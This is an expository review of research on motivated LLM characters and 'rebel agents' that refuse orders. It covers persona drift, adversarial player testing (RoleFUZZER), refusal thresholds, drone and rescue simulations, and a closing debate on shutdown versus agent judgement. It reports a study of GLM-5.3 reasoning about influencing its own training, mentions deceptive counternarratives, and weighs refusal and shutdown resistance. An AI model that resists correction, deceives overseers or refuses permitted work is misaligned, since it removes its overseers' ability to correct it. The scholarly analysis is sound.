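A system can also write down what each character wants before the character speaks. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that continues novels from a chosen point. Its world model sets the participants, location and situation of the next scene, and its character agent then writes a motivation for each participant.

This motivation applies to a single scene, so it is closer to a goal than to a lasting motive. The character's lasting motives are in its profile, which the system revises after each scene. A hidden tracker collects weak signs of change, so an honest character doesn't become a thief after one lapse but might after several.

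The world model plans the scene before the character has a reason to be in it. If the plan puts a loyal guard at the gate at midnight with the besiegers outside, the character agent could give him a new motive for opening the gate. Only his profile constrains this, and a weak model may not follow it closely enough.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the quality of these motivations and how well the characters' behaviour followed from them, both from 0 to 100.

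| Model | Quality of the motivation | Behaviour that follows from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 83.9 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.2 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on EvolvingWorld data | 49.9 | 55.6 |

The stronger models were better at acting on a motivation than at inventing a good one. Llama and the untrained Qwen wrote passable motivations but largely failed to act on them. Training Qwen on scenes from novels greatly improved its behaviour but not its motivations. Because the judge and the top scorer come from the same company, small differences near the top may not be meaningful.

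Zong and colleagues also compared their system, EvolvingWorld, with BookWorld, which updates characters' goals but not their whole profiles. With GPT-5.3 Chat, motivations scored 84 in EvolvingWorld and 62 in BookWorld. The systems differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that a model writes better motivations for a character when it has a fuller and more current profile of them.

These are the most encouraging results for language-model characters, but the characters interacted only with each other. No player took part, so nobody was trying to talk them out of their motives.

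### Drifting and giving in

Persona drift is a character's gradual departure from its assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, which is very little play. One proposed cause is that the prompt stays the same length as the conversation grows, so the character's profile in the prompt has less influence on each reply. A companion might refuse to steal from the first shop but agree at the fifth, although nothing in the story has given it a reason to change its mind.

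*SPASM* (2026) includes a way to measure drift in a character's motivations. It asks the character about them at the start and again as the conversation continues. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates

Drift*ₜ* = *d*(emb(*rₜ*), emb(*r*₀))

where *r*₀ is the first answer, *rₜ* is the answer at turn *t*, emb is the conversion into numbers, and *d* is the cosine distance, which grows as the two lists point in more different directions. The question helps to reveal whether a character's own motives are giving way to generic or socially approved ones. A companion that first said it hated thieves because one had ruined its family might later say that it just wants to help its friends.

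The measure has two weaknesses for this purpose. A companion that learns to forgive thieves during the story would also score as drifting. And the measure could miss drift in a companion that steals from shops but keeps describing its honesty in the same words.

Staying in character may be harder for a model when the player gives orders than when the player makes conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) separates interview questions, such as what the character's favourite book is, from dialogues in which the user wants something done. It describes the second kind as more challenging because the model has to follow instructions and stay in role at the same time.

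Other characters are compliant from the start, so they have nothing to drift from. In *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) generated 1,000 characters with each of several methods, 100 for each of ten realistic or fantastical settings. They asked the characters everyday questions and had a model sort the replies into compliance, deflection and refusal. Characters made with two earlier methods overwhelmingly complied, and they tended to agree with conventional moral statements whoever they were supposed to be.

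The researchers' method, PersonaWeaver, assigns each character a way of reacting from a prepared list, which includes refusals and deflections. Characters then refused and deflected much more often. This shows that a model can play an uncooperative character when prompted to. But the method assigns reactions at random and then removes only implausible combinations, so a farmer may dodge questions simply because he was assigned that reaction. A rebel agent needs a reason to refuse some orders and not others. The questions were also harmless, so the study doesn't show what these characters would do if somebody told them to rob a neighbour.

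A character's personality may also make it give in to pressure. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) links a persona's agreeableness to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Shirvani and Ware's formulas made an agreeable guard more likely to adopt his brother's goal, but scaled this effect by their relationship. A prompt that calls a companion warm and kind makes no such adjustment, so the companion may become easier for anyone to persuade, including a player it has good reason to distrust.

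### Selfish characters and villains

If models pull characters towards helpfulness, the effect should be greatest for characters who are supposed to be unhelpful. Yi and colleagues tested this with 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other models listed the inconsistencies in each portrayal and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

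where *D* is the total severity, *D*ₘ is the worst single inconsistency and *T* is the number of turns the character spoke. The last term compensates for the fact that longer parts offer more chances to slip.

| Type of character | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the decline occurs between flawed characters and egoists. Models apparently have more trouble playing a selfish character than making that character malicious as well. Among villains, the worst-played traits included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness.

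In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative queen, is trying to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve gave away vital information for almost nothing and Erawan started shoving. That kind of behavior would be a serious problem for Smith, who has to stay pleasant while he falsifies the accounts for his revenge, because losing his temper at the first question would warn the warden.

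Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and selfishness. Models with a reputation for strong safety training did rank low as villains, but the study compared different models, not the same model with and without that training. Safety training also doesn't easily explain why portrayals of loyal paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, slightly more than the 3.39 for manipulative villains, since loyalty is a virtue. Models may have trouble sustaining some motives whether they are good or bad, including the loyalty that the castle guard needs.

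*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it reverses one part of a character's profile and leaves the rest unchanged. Reversing only the motivations lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 4.80 to 4.36 for moral characters and raised it from 4.47 to 4.60 for immoral ones. DeepSeek-v3.2 showed the same pattern, so the difficulty seems to depend at least partly on the motives and not just on the particular characters.

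### Three refusals that look alike

Suppose the player orders the honest companion to burn down the amulet shop with the shopkeeper inside, and the companion refuses. The companion may be refusing because murder conflicts with its motives. The underlying model may be refusing, for safety reasons, to write the scene for any character. Or the narrator may be blocking the fire because the shopkeeper appears in the next act.

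The player sees the same unburnt shop in each case. A designer can find the cause by changing one thing at a time and giving the order again:

| Cause | Change that should remove the refusal | Change that should make no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The character's motives | Rewrite the profile so that the companion is a ruthless killer | Remove the shopkeeper from the rest of the plot |
| The model's safety training | Use a model with different safety training | Rewrite the profile |
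| The narrator's plot | Remove the shopkeeper from the rest of the plot | Rewrite the profile |

More than one cause can apply at once, and then no single change will be enough. Without such a test, an author may attribute a companion's moral objections to the character when they come from the model, and find out only when the companion readily agrees to a crime that doesn't trigger the model's refusals.

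*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's own habits can differ from the motives of the character it plays. One of its test characters is Lord Malachar, an undead king who despises mortals. His prompt requires him to stay menacing, reject every offer of friendship or alliance, and never admit that he is in a game. It also requires him to ease off at once if the player uses the safeword "lantern" or shows real distress. A simulated player pressed him on these rules in conversations of up to eight turns, with 240 conversations planned per model.

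| Share of conversations with a clear breach | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Became friendly or cooperative | 0.5% | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Stepped out of character | 4.0% | 19.7% | 73.0% |
| Ignored a safety signal | 58.0% | 62.4% | 3.8% |
| Became too graphic or hateful | 19.0% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

The first row comes closest to a direct test of whether a character keeps its motives under player pressure. Malachar almost never gave in when played by Qwen, but did in more than a quarter of conversations when played by Haiku. His motive is unusually easy to keep, though, because he can satisfy it by scorning everything the player proposes, whereas an honest companion has to carry out nearly all its orders and refuse only a few.

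Qwen's Malachar also stayed menacing when the player really wanted to stop. Within the story, a plea for mercy and a real request to stop can look similar, but the model must respond to them in opposite ways. Haiku did much better at this but far worse at staying in role. Ghate and colleagues suggest that its safety habits are the reason. Admitting that the scene was a game also counted as stepping out of role, so the 73% is not a rate of safety refusals. Stepping out was most common when the player tried to use the game's controls or leave the scene.

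The program searched for player behaviour that caused breaches and then tried variations on it, so these figures don't predict what an ordinary player would see. The search does show that Haiku's lapses weren't just chance, because variations on players who had already made Haiku's Malachar breach a rule succeeded again in 86% of conversations.

### Giving the model a separate decision

Some systems choose an NPC's goal separately from the dialogue. In *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025), a language model receives the NPC's personality, its memories and a list of possible goals, such as saving Peter or putting out a fire, and picks one. An ordinary planner then works out the steps. Under this design, an honest companion could turn down the goal of having the shopkeeper imprisoned, provided that the list contained another goal. It could still steal the amulet, because the planner that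 chooses between buying and stealing does not receive the companion's personality.

*GenLARP* (2025) describes characters that store memories, emotions, motivations and beliefs separately from the conversation, and whose relationships can include trust thresholds. A trust threshold could work much like a rebellion threshold if the companion obeyed only a player it trusted enough. Stored values are also harder for a player to override by arguing than a paragraph in a prompt, unless the same model updates them after reading the player's arguments.

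A simpler remedy would be to ask the model whether an order conflicts with the character's motives before asking for the character's reply. Reasoning alone probably isn't enough. In Yi and colleagues' tests, models played egoists and villains slightly worse when they reasoned before answering.

Asking the model a specific question first might work better. *CHARM* (2026), which studies what a character should know rather than its motives, finds that models often recognise the limits of a role and then overstep them anyway. They did better when they had to identify the limit first, in the same conversation. The researchers caution that this may only reflect a tendency to stay consistent with the previous answer. That would be almost as good for a story character, because if saying that theft is wrong makes the companion less likely to steal, the author gets the intended refusal. But a player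 could exploit the same tendency by first getting the companion to agree that taking an amulet from a rich shopkeeper isn't really theft.

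## Whether an agent should have motives that override instructions

By 2017, Coman and David Aha, then both at the US Naval Research Laboratory, were arguing that agents used for real work, as well as characters in stories, should be able to refuse orders. A drone that carries out a bad order can hurt somebody, which is more serious than a companion character spoiling a scene by giving in and stealing an amulet.

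### Cara and the director

Aha and Coman make their case with seven episodes in the life of someone called Cara. She says no to her parents as a small child, and argues with the director of a high-school film project about how to deliver her lines. Later, she disagrees with a majority that is wrong, turns down a job that would teach her nothing, and refuses to continue an engineering project until her supervisor delays the release to fix a dangerous flaw. She also refuses a task that would overwork her teammates, and leads a protest for social justice. Aha and Coman then ask what changes if Cara is a machine whose name stands for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent". They suggest that people would now imagine a robot uprising, although her reasons could be just as good.

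A character in an interactive narrative could object to its drama manager much as Cara, the actor, objects to her director, because the order doesn't suit the part. The engineer example applies the same argument to safety. Aha and Coman think every member of a team of people and machines should care about safety, ethics and the rest of the team, so any member should resist an action that threatens any of these.

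They also think an agent usually rebels because it has different information from the person giving the order. For example, a delivery robot may see a child who is hidden from its operator by a parked van. This difference is a good reason to let an agent object, but a weaker reason to let it keep refusing, because once the robot has reported the child, the operator can withdraw the order.

Cara is also right in every episode that matters. The flaw in the project is real, and the majority is mistaken. An engineer who held up a release over an imaginary flaw might feel just as certain and refuse just as firmly. The episodes therefore support refusal by agents with good judgement, but they don't help a designer tell whether an agent has it.

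Some of Cara's reasons are also hard to apply to a machine. She can turn down a dull job because her career is her own. Aha and Coman suggest that an agent might object to a task that didn't use its strengths or teach it anything. That might suit an owner who wants the agent to keep learning, but not a hospital that bought a robot to carry laundry.

Aha and Coman leave open what should trigger a refusal. They suggest it could be a threshold on discontent, which they illustrate with a line of code that makes the agent rebel when its discontent exceeds 5. It could also be a single event serious enough to trigger rebellion, or a set of conditions that the agent checks.

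A discontent threshold makes more sense for a character than for a delivery robot. Like the 2015 bot's bad mood, discontent can build up for reasons unrelated to the order. If the operator told a robot with no discontent to drive at a pedestrian, it would refuse only if that one order added more than 5 points. A rule to always refuse such orders would be simpler and more reliable.

In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) suggest that rebel agents could help ensure that a task is done correctly and could contribute different points of view, but they also consider the risks. They discuss "counternarrative intelligence", the ability to produce and use an alternative narrative to support, express or justify rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively".

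For instance, an operator might describe a drone's next flight as a routine delivery, while the drone describes it as a flight over a crowd with a failing rotor. If the rotor is failing, the drone's version is useful and the operator will probably change the plan. If the drone has invented the fault because it dislikes crowds, a mechanic will inspect a healthy rotor while the drone's dislike of crowds goes unnoticed.

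Deception can serve a story, as when Smith conceals his revenge from the warden, but in a working agent it takes away the operator's best chance of discovering that a motive is faulty. Even a sincere report can be wrong, since a drone with a broken sensor could report a fault that doesn't exist. The operator would need the sensor readings as well as the drone's account.

### A believable motive and a correct one

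A character's motives have to be coherent but don't have to be correct. A knight who won't cross running water because a witch once cursed him may be an excellent character, as long as he refuses at every stream. A delivery robot with the same aversion is defective, and its consistency makes the defect worse because it will fail at every bridge. The 2015 proposal to let users teach a bot its emotions could have produced either a good character or a defective machine.

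Mistakes also do more harm outside fiction. A player whose companion wrongly refuses to fetch an amulet can reload a saved game, but a patient may go without a drug if a hospital robot wrongly refuses to deliver it.

Even an agent with fairly good judgement would wrongly refuse many good orders if bad orders were rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 orders are bad. The agent recognises 9 of them, but it also wrongly objects to 5% of the 990 good orders, or about 50, so about 50 of its 59 refusals are mistakes. Letting it refuse is worthwhile only if carrying out a bad order does, on average, more than about 5.5 times as much harm as refusing a good one. This is easily true of an order that could kill someone, but not of an order to fetch the wrong cup.

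The agent could ask for confirmation instead of refusing. Each of the 50 false alarms would then delay somebody by a few seconds, and a person who had made a mistake would get a chance to notice it. But a person who intended harm would confirm the order. The case for a motive that nobody can override therefore depends mostly on malicious users, since asking is enough for careless ones.

A motive that withstands malicious users may also withstand correction. For example, a shopping robot might have a motive against taking things without paying. A thief tells it that everything in the shop is free today, and the next day its owner tells it that the shop is giving away samples. Both give the robot the same sort of reason to do something that looks like theft. If the designer makes the robot ignore such reasons, it will resist its owner as well as the thief. Making the motive stronger or weaker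 can't separate the two cases, so the robot has to know who is speaking or check with the shop.

An author who gives a character the wrong motive can rewrite the character, who cannot interfere. Developers can similarly retrain a language model, but a model that knows about training might act to influence the result. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a post from the AI safety group Apollo Research, report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons this way without prompting. In some transcripts, it decides how to act partly by considering that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, or by considering what kind of agent it wants to be in future. It appears to protect goals it believes its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve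 goals its developers would want to remove, by behaving well in training and pursuing those goals afterwards. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of GLM-5.3's attempts to work out how training would reward it. They did not observe GLM-5.3 protecting a bad goal, but their results make resistance to correction a more practical concern than it was for the bots of 2015.

### Drones that object to spraying

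Simulations offer some evidence on when refusal helps. In *The Ideal Rebellion* (2018), Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues looked for the best amount of refusal. Their simulated drones spray invasive plants with a herbicide that also kills any endangered plant within one square. An operator wants all the invasive plants gone, while the drones have a motive to protect the endangered ones.

When a drone detects an endangered plant near its target, it tells the operator that it objects and why, and suggests other targets if it can find any. The operator either accepts the objection or insists. If the operator insists, the drone either gives in or refuses, and its decision is final. One drone can also cause another to object by warning it about an endangered plant it hasn't seen.

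Both decisions depend on chance. If the operator insists with probability *r* and the drone then gives in with probability *q*, the drone sprays after a single objection with probability

*P*(spray) = *rq*

For example, if both probabilities are 0.5, the drone sprays a quarter of the time. Boggs and colleagues call *q* the drone's "rebelliousness", although a higher value makes the drone more obedient.

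They put five drones and one operator on a 10 × 10 grid and varied *r* and *q* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They also varied how crowded the grid was and the ratio of endangered to invasive plants, and ran each combination of settings three times.

As expected, more refusals saved more endangered plants and left more invasive ones alive. Raising *q* from 0 to 1 changed both percentages by about 20 points, while raising *r* from 0 to 1 changed them by about 60. Boggs and colleagues explain that a drone's stubbornness matters only if the operator insists. But the operator's insistence also matters only if the drone might give in, and the two probabilities have equal weight in *rq*, so a single exchange can't explain the difference. Perhaps an insistent operator could repeat the order, or give it to another drone, until one of them sprayed.

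Boggs and colleagues then scored the missions three ways, weighting the invasive plants twice as heavily as the endangered ones, half as heavily, or equally. The example below uses invented percentages in which a mission that gains a point on one measure loses a point on the other, roughly as happened in the simulation.

| | Invasive plants removed | Endangered plants surviving | Score if removal counts double | Score if both count equally | Score if survival counts double |
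| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones that always give in | 90% | 40% | 73 | 65 | 57 |
| Drones that never give in | 50% | 80% | 60 | 65 | 70 |

The real results followed the same pattern. Refusal raised the score when the endangered plants had more weight, lowered it when the invasive plants did, and made no difference when the weights were equal.

Boggs and colleagues summarise this as higher scores within "the ideal rate of rebellion", but they give no number for that rate. The pattern suggests that the ideal is as much refusal as possible under one scoring rule and as little as possible under another. This is still a useful result. The drones' motive was the same throughout, which shows that its value depended on how closely it matched the mission's real purpose.

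They conclude that a rebellious agent would need to estimate how the mission will be judged and how likely the operator is to insist. The first estimate would help, but a drone that knew the endangered plants mattered more could save them because the people in charge wanted it to, and would hardly need a motive of its own. The second estimate seems riskier, since a drone that could predict which operators give way easily could learn to object mainly to their orders.

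### Five rescue vehicles

The drones weighed an order against a motive, but a rescue vehicle may also have to weigh one person's life against another's. In September 2026, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared five designs for such a vehicle in *Moral Rebel Agents*.

In each simulated mission, five victims wait on a 20 × 20 grid, and the user orders the vehicle to rescue one of them. The vehicle can carry two people to safety but must reach each victim within 45 units of time. Five hazard zones, each 4 × 4 cells, represent dangers such as fire or flooding, and entering one breaks a built-in rule.

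The designs differ in what they allow the vehicle to do along the way:

- The **compliant** vehicle, which the paper calls "amoral", goes straight for the assigned victim and ignores everything else.
- The **utilitarian** vehicle also picks up other victims whenever this raises a score, even if it has to cross hazards.
- The **deontic** vehicle goes only for the assigned victim, but follows the rule against entering hazards.
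- The **utilitarian-deontic** vehicle picks up other victims and follows the rule.
- The **dutiful** vehicle does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. It makes at most one detour per mission.

In the researchers' example, the user assigns the vehicle to rescue a victim named John while another victim, Sheila, is nearby. The utilitarian vehicle crosses hazards to reach her, and John's time runs out. The utilitarian-deontic vehicle takes a safe route to her and also loses John. The dutiful vehicle calculates that it can't reach both in time, so it rescues John first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

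Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every design on the same 1,000 random missions, first with hazards that slowed the vehicle and then with hazards that did not. A step into a hazard took six units of time in the first condition and one in the second.

| Design | Assigned rescues completed when hazards cost time | Assigned rescues completed when they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 72.6% | 100% |
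| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Relatively few | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The dutiful vehicle made extra rescues while completing essentially as many assigned rescues as the deontic one. It also saved the most people overall when hazards caused delays. When they didn't, it saved an average of 1.54 people per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic vehicle, so abandoning the assigned victim didn't save more lives.

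The scoring formula may explain this result. It awards 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death, with smaller deductions for time and exposure to hazards. A clear five-step detour to pick up Sheila gains the vehicle 50 points and loses it 5 for time. John is still alive then, so the formula subtracts nothing for him even if the detour has made it impossible to reach him. A utilitarian vehicle that looked ahead to the end of the mission would count his death and might do much better. The experiment therefore gives good reason to check whether a detour endangers an assigned task, but it is only weak evidence against judging actions by their consequences.

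The built-in rule helped when hazards wasted time, but when they didn't, the deontic vehicle missed 189 of the 1,000 assigned victims. The hazard zones cover up to 80 of the 400 cells, or 20% of the map, so most of the missed victims were probably inside a zone that the vehicle would not enter.

Hazards can't damage the vehicle or its passengers in this simulation, so once they stopped causing delays, the rule protected nobody. The vehicle still followed it just as strictly. A real fire could destroy the vehicle and kill everyone on board, and the rule might then be right. Like the agents that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built with R-HTN, the vehicle has no way to find out what its rule is for. A person watching from a control room could tell it that the smoke was harmless, but none of the five designs consults anyone during a mission.

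The users in both studies also have decent aims. The drones' operator wants to remove harmful plants, and the vehicle's user wants to save a life. A vehicle committed to its assigned task is a good design for a rescue, but it would be dangerous if somebody ordered it to block an ambulance. Malicious orders are the strongest reason to give an agent motives that override instructions, and neither study includes such an order.

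### Who has the last word

Some researchers argue that disobeying an order can serve the person who gave it. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that most cooperative AI systems obey too rigidly, even when following an instruction would be counterproductive or unsafe, and proposes a scale of agency levels for AI teammates. In *Bad AI, Good AI*, Mirsky (2025) describes a challenge to build a guide robot that can disobey intelligently. Such a robot must, among other things, reason about other agents' goals and choose when to interrupt.

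A guide robot that refuses to step into traffic disobeys its user's instruction but serves the user's goal of crossing safely. The robot needs no goal of its own to do this, so its refusal is much easier to justify than one based on discontent or personal growth. Its designers also have a clearer way to test it, since they can ask the user afterwards whether the robot was right to stop.

The user still needs to know that the robot has stopped on purpose and why, and probably needs some way to override it. The override is harder to design than the explanation. A user who can always override the robot may walk in front of a quiet electric car that only the robot has detected, but without any override, a robot with a faulty sensor could keep the user inside a burning building.

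An earlier robot by Briggs and Scheutz, as Boggs and colleagues describe it, offers a partial solution. It refused to walk off a ledge until a person promised to catch it, and refused to walk into an obstacle until the person explained that the obstacle wasn't solid. In both cases, the person gave the robot information that corrected its judgement about the order's safety without changing its motive to avoid harm. But anyone willing to lie can send the robot off the ledge, so the method works best with honest users, who are the least likely to give a bad order deliberately.

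Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI division published a code on 14 September for AI that stays firmly under human control instead of acting on its own. The code's guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI". Microsoft put the 37-page draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, out to public consultation, and it is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Taken strictly, firm human control would require a model to accept shutdown whenever the person in charge orders it, and to give up on a task that it could finish only by getting around limits people have set.

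The advantage of this approach is that designers don't have to get every motive right first. If a rescue vehicle's rule turns out to make it leave people in harmless smoke, an engineer can stop the vehicle and change the rule, whereas a vehicle that resisted the engineer would keep leaving people there.

A model that followed this strict reading would fail at a task rather than break a rule, like the nonadaptive R-HTN agent, so it wouldn't be compliant in the sense that rebel-agent researchers use. A designer could also give a companion both a motive against stealing and a duty to accept shutdown. The player could then dismiss the companion at any time but could never make it steal, and the companion couldn't force the player to act.

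This arrangement works as long as stopping is safe. It fails if somebody orders the vehicle to shut down while it is carrying Sheila through a fire. The vehicle should keep driving if the order comes from a hijacker, but stop at once if it comes from an engineer who has seen that the vehicle is about to run over people hidden by the smoke. It may not be able to tell which of them gave the order.

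Always stopping when ordered would sometimes kill Sheila, and the draft's emphasis on human control offers little protection if the hijacker is the one in control. A vehicle that decides for itself would save her from the hijacker but might run over the people in the smoke. The case for stopping currently looks stronger because engineers already know how to restrict who can send a shutdown order, using passwords and keys, for example. Also, neither the drone study nor the rescue study offers a way to check that an agent's motives are good enough to overrule the person who sends the order.
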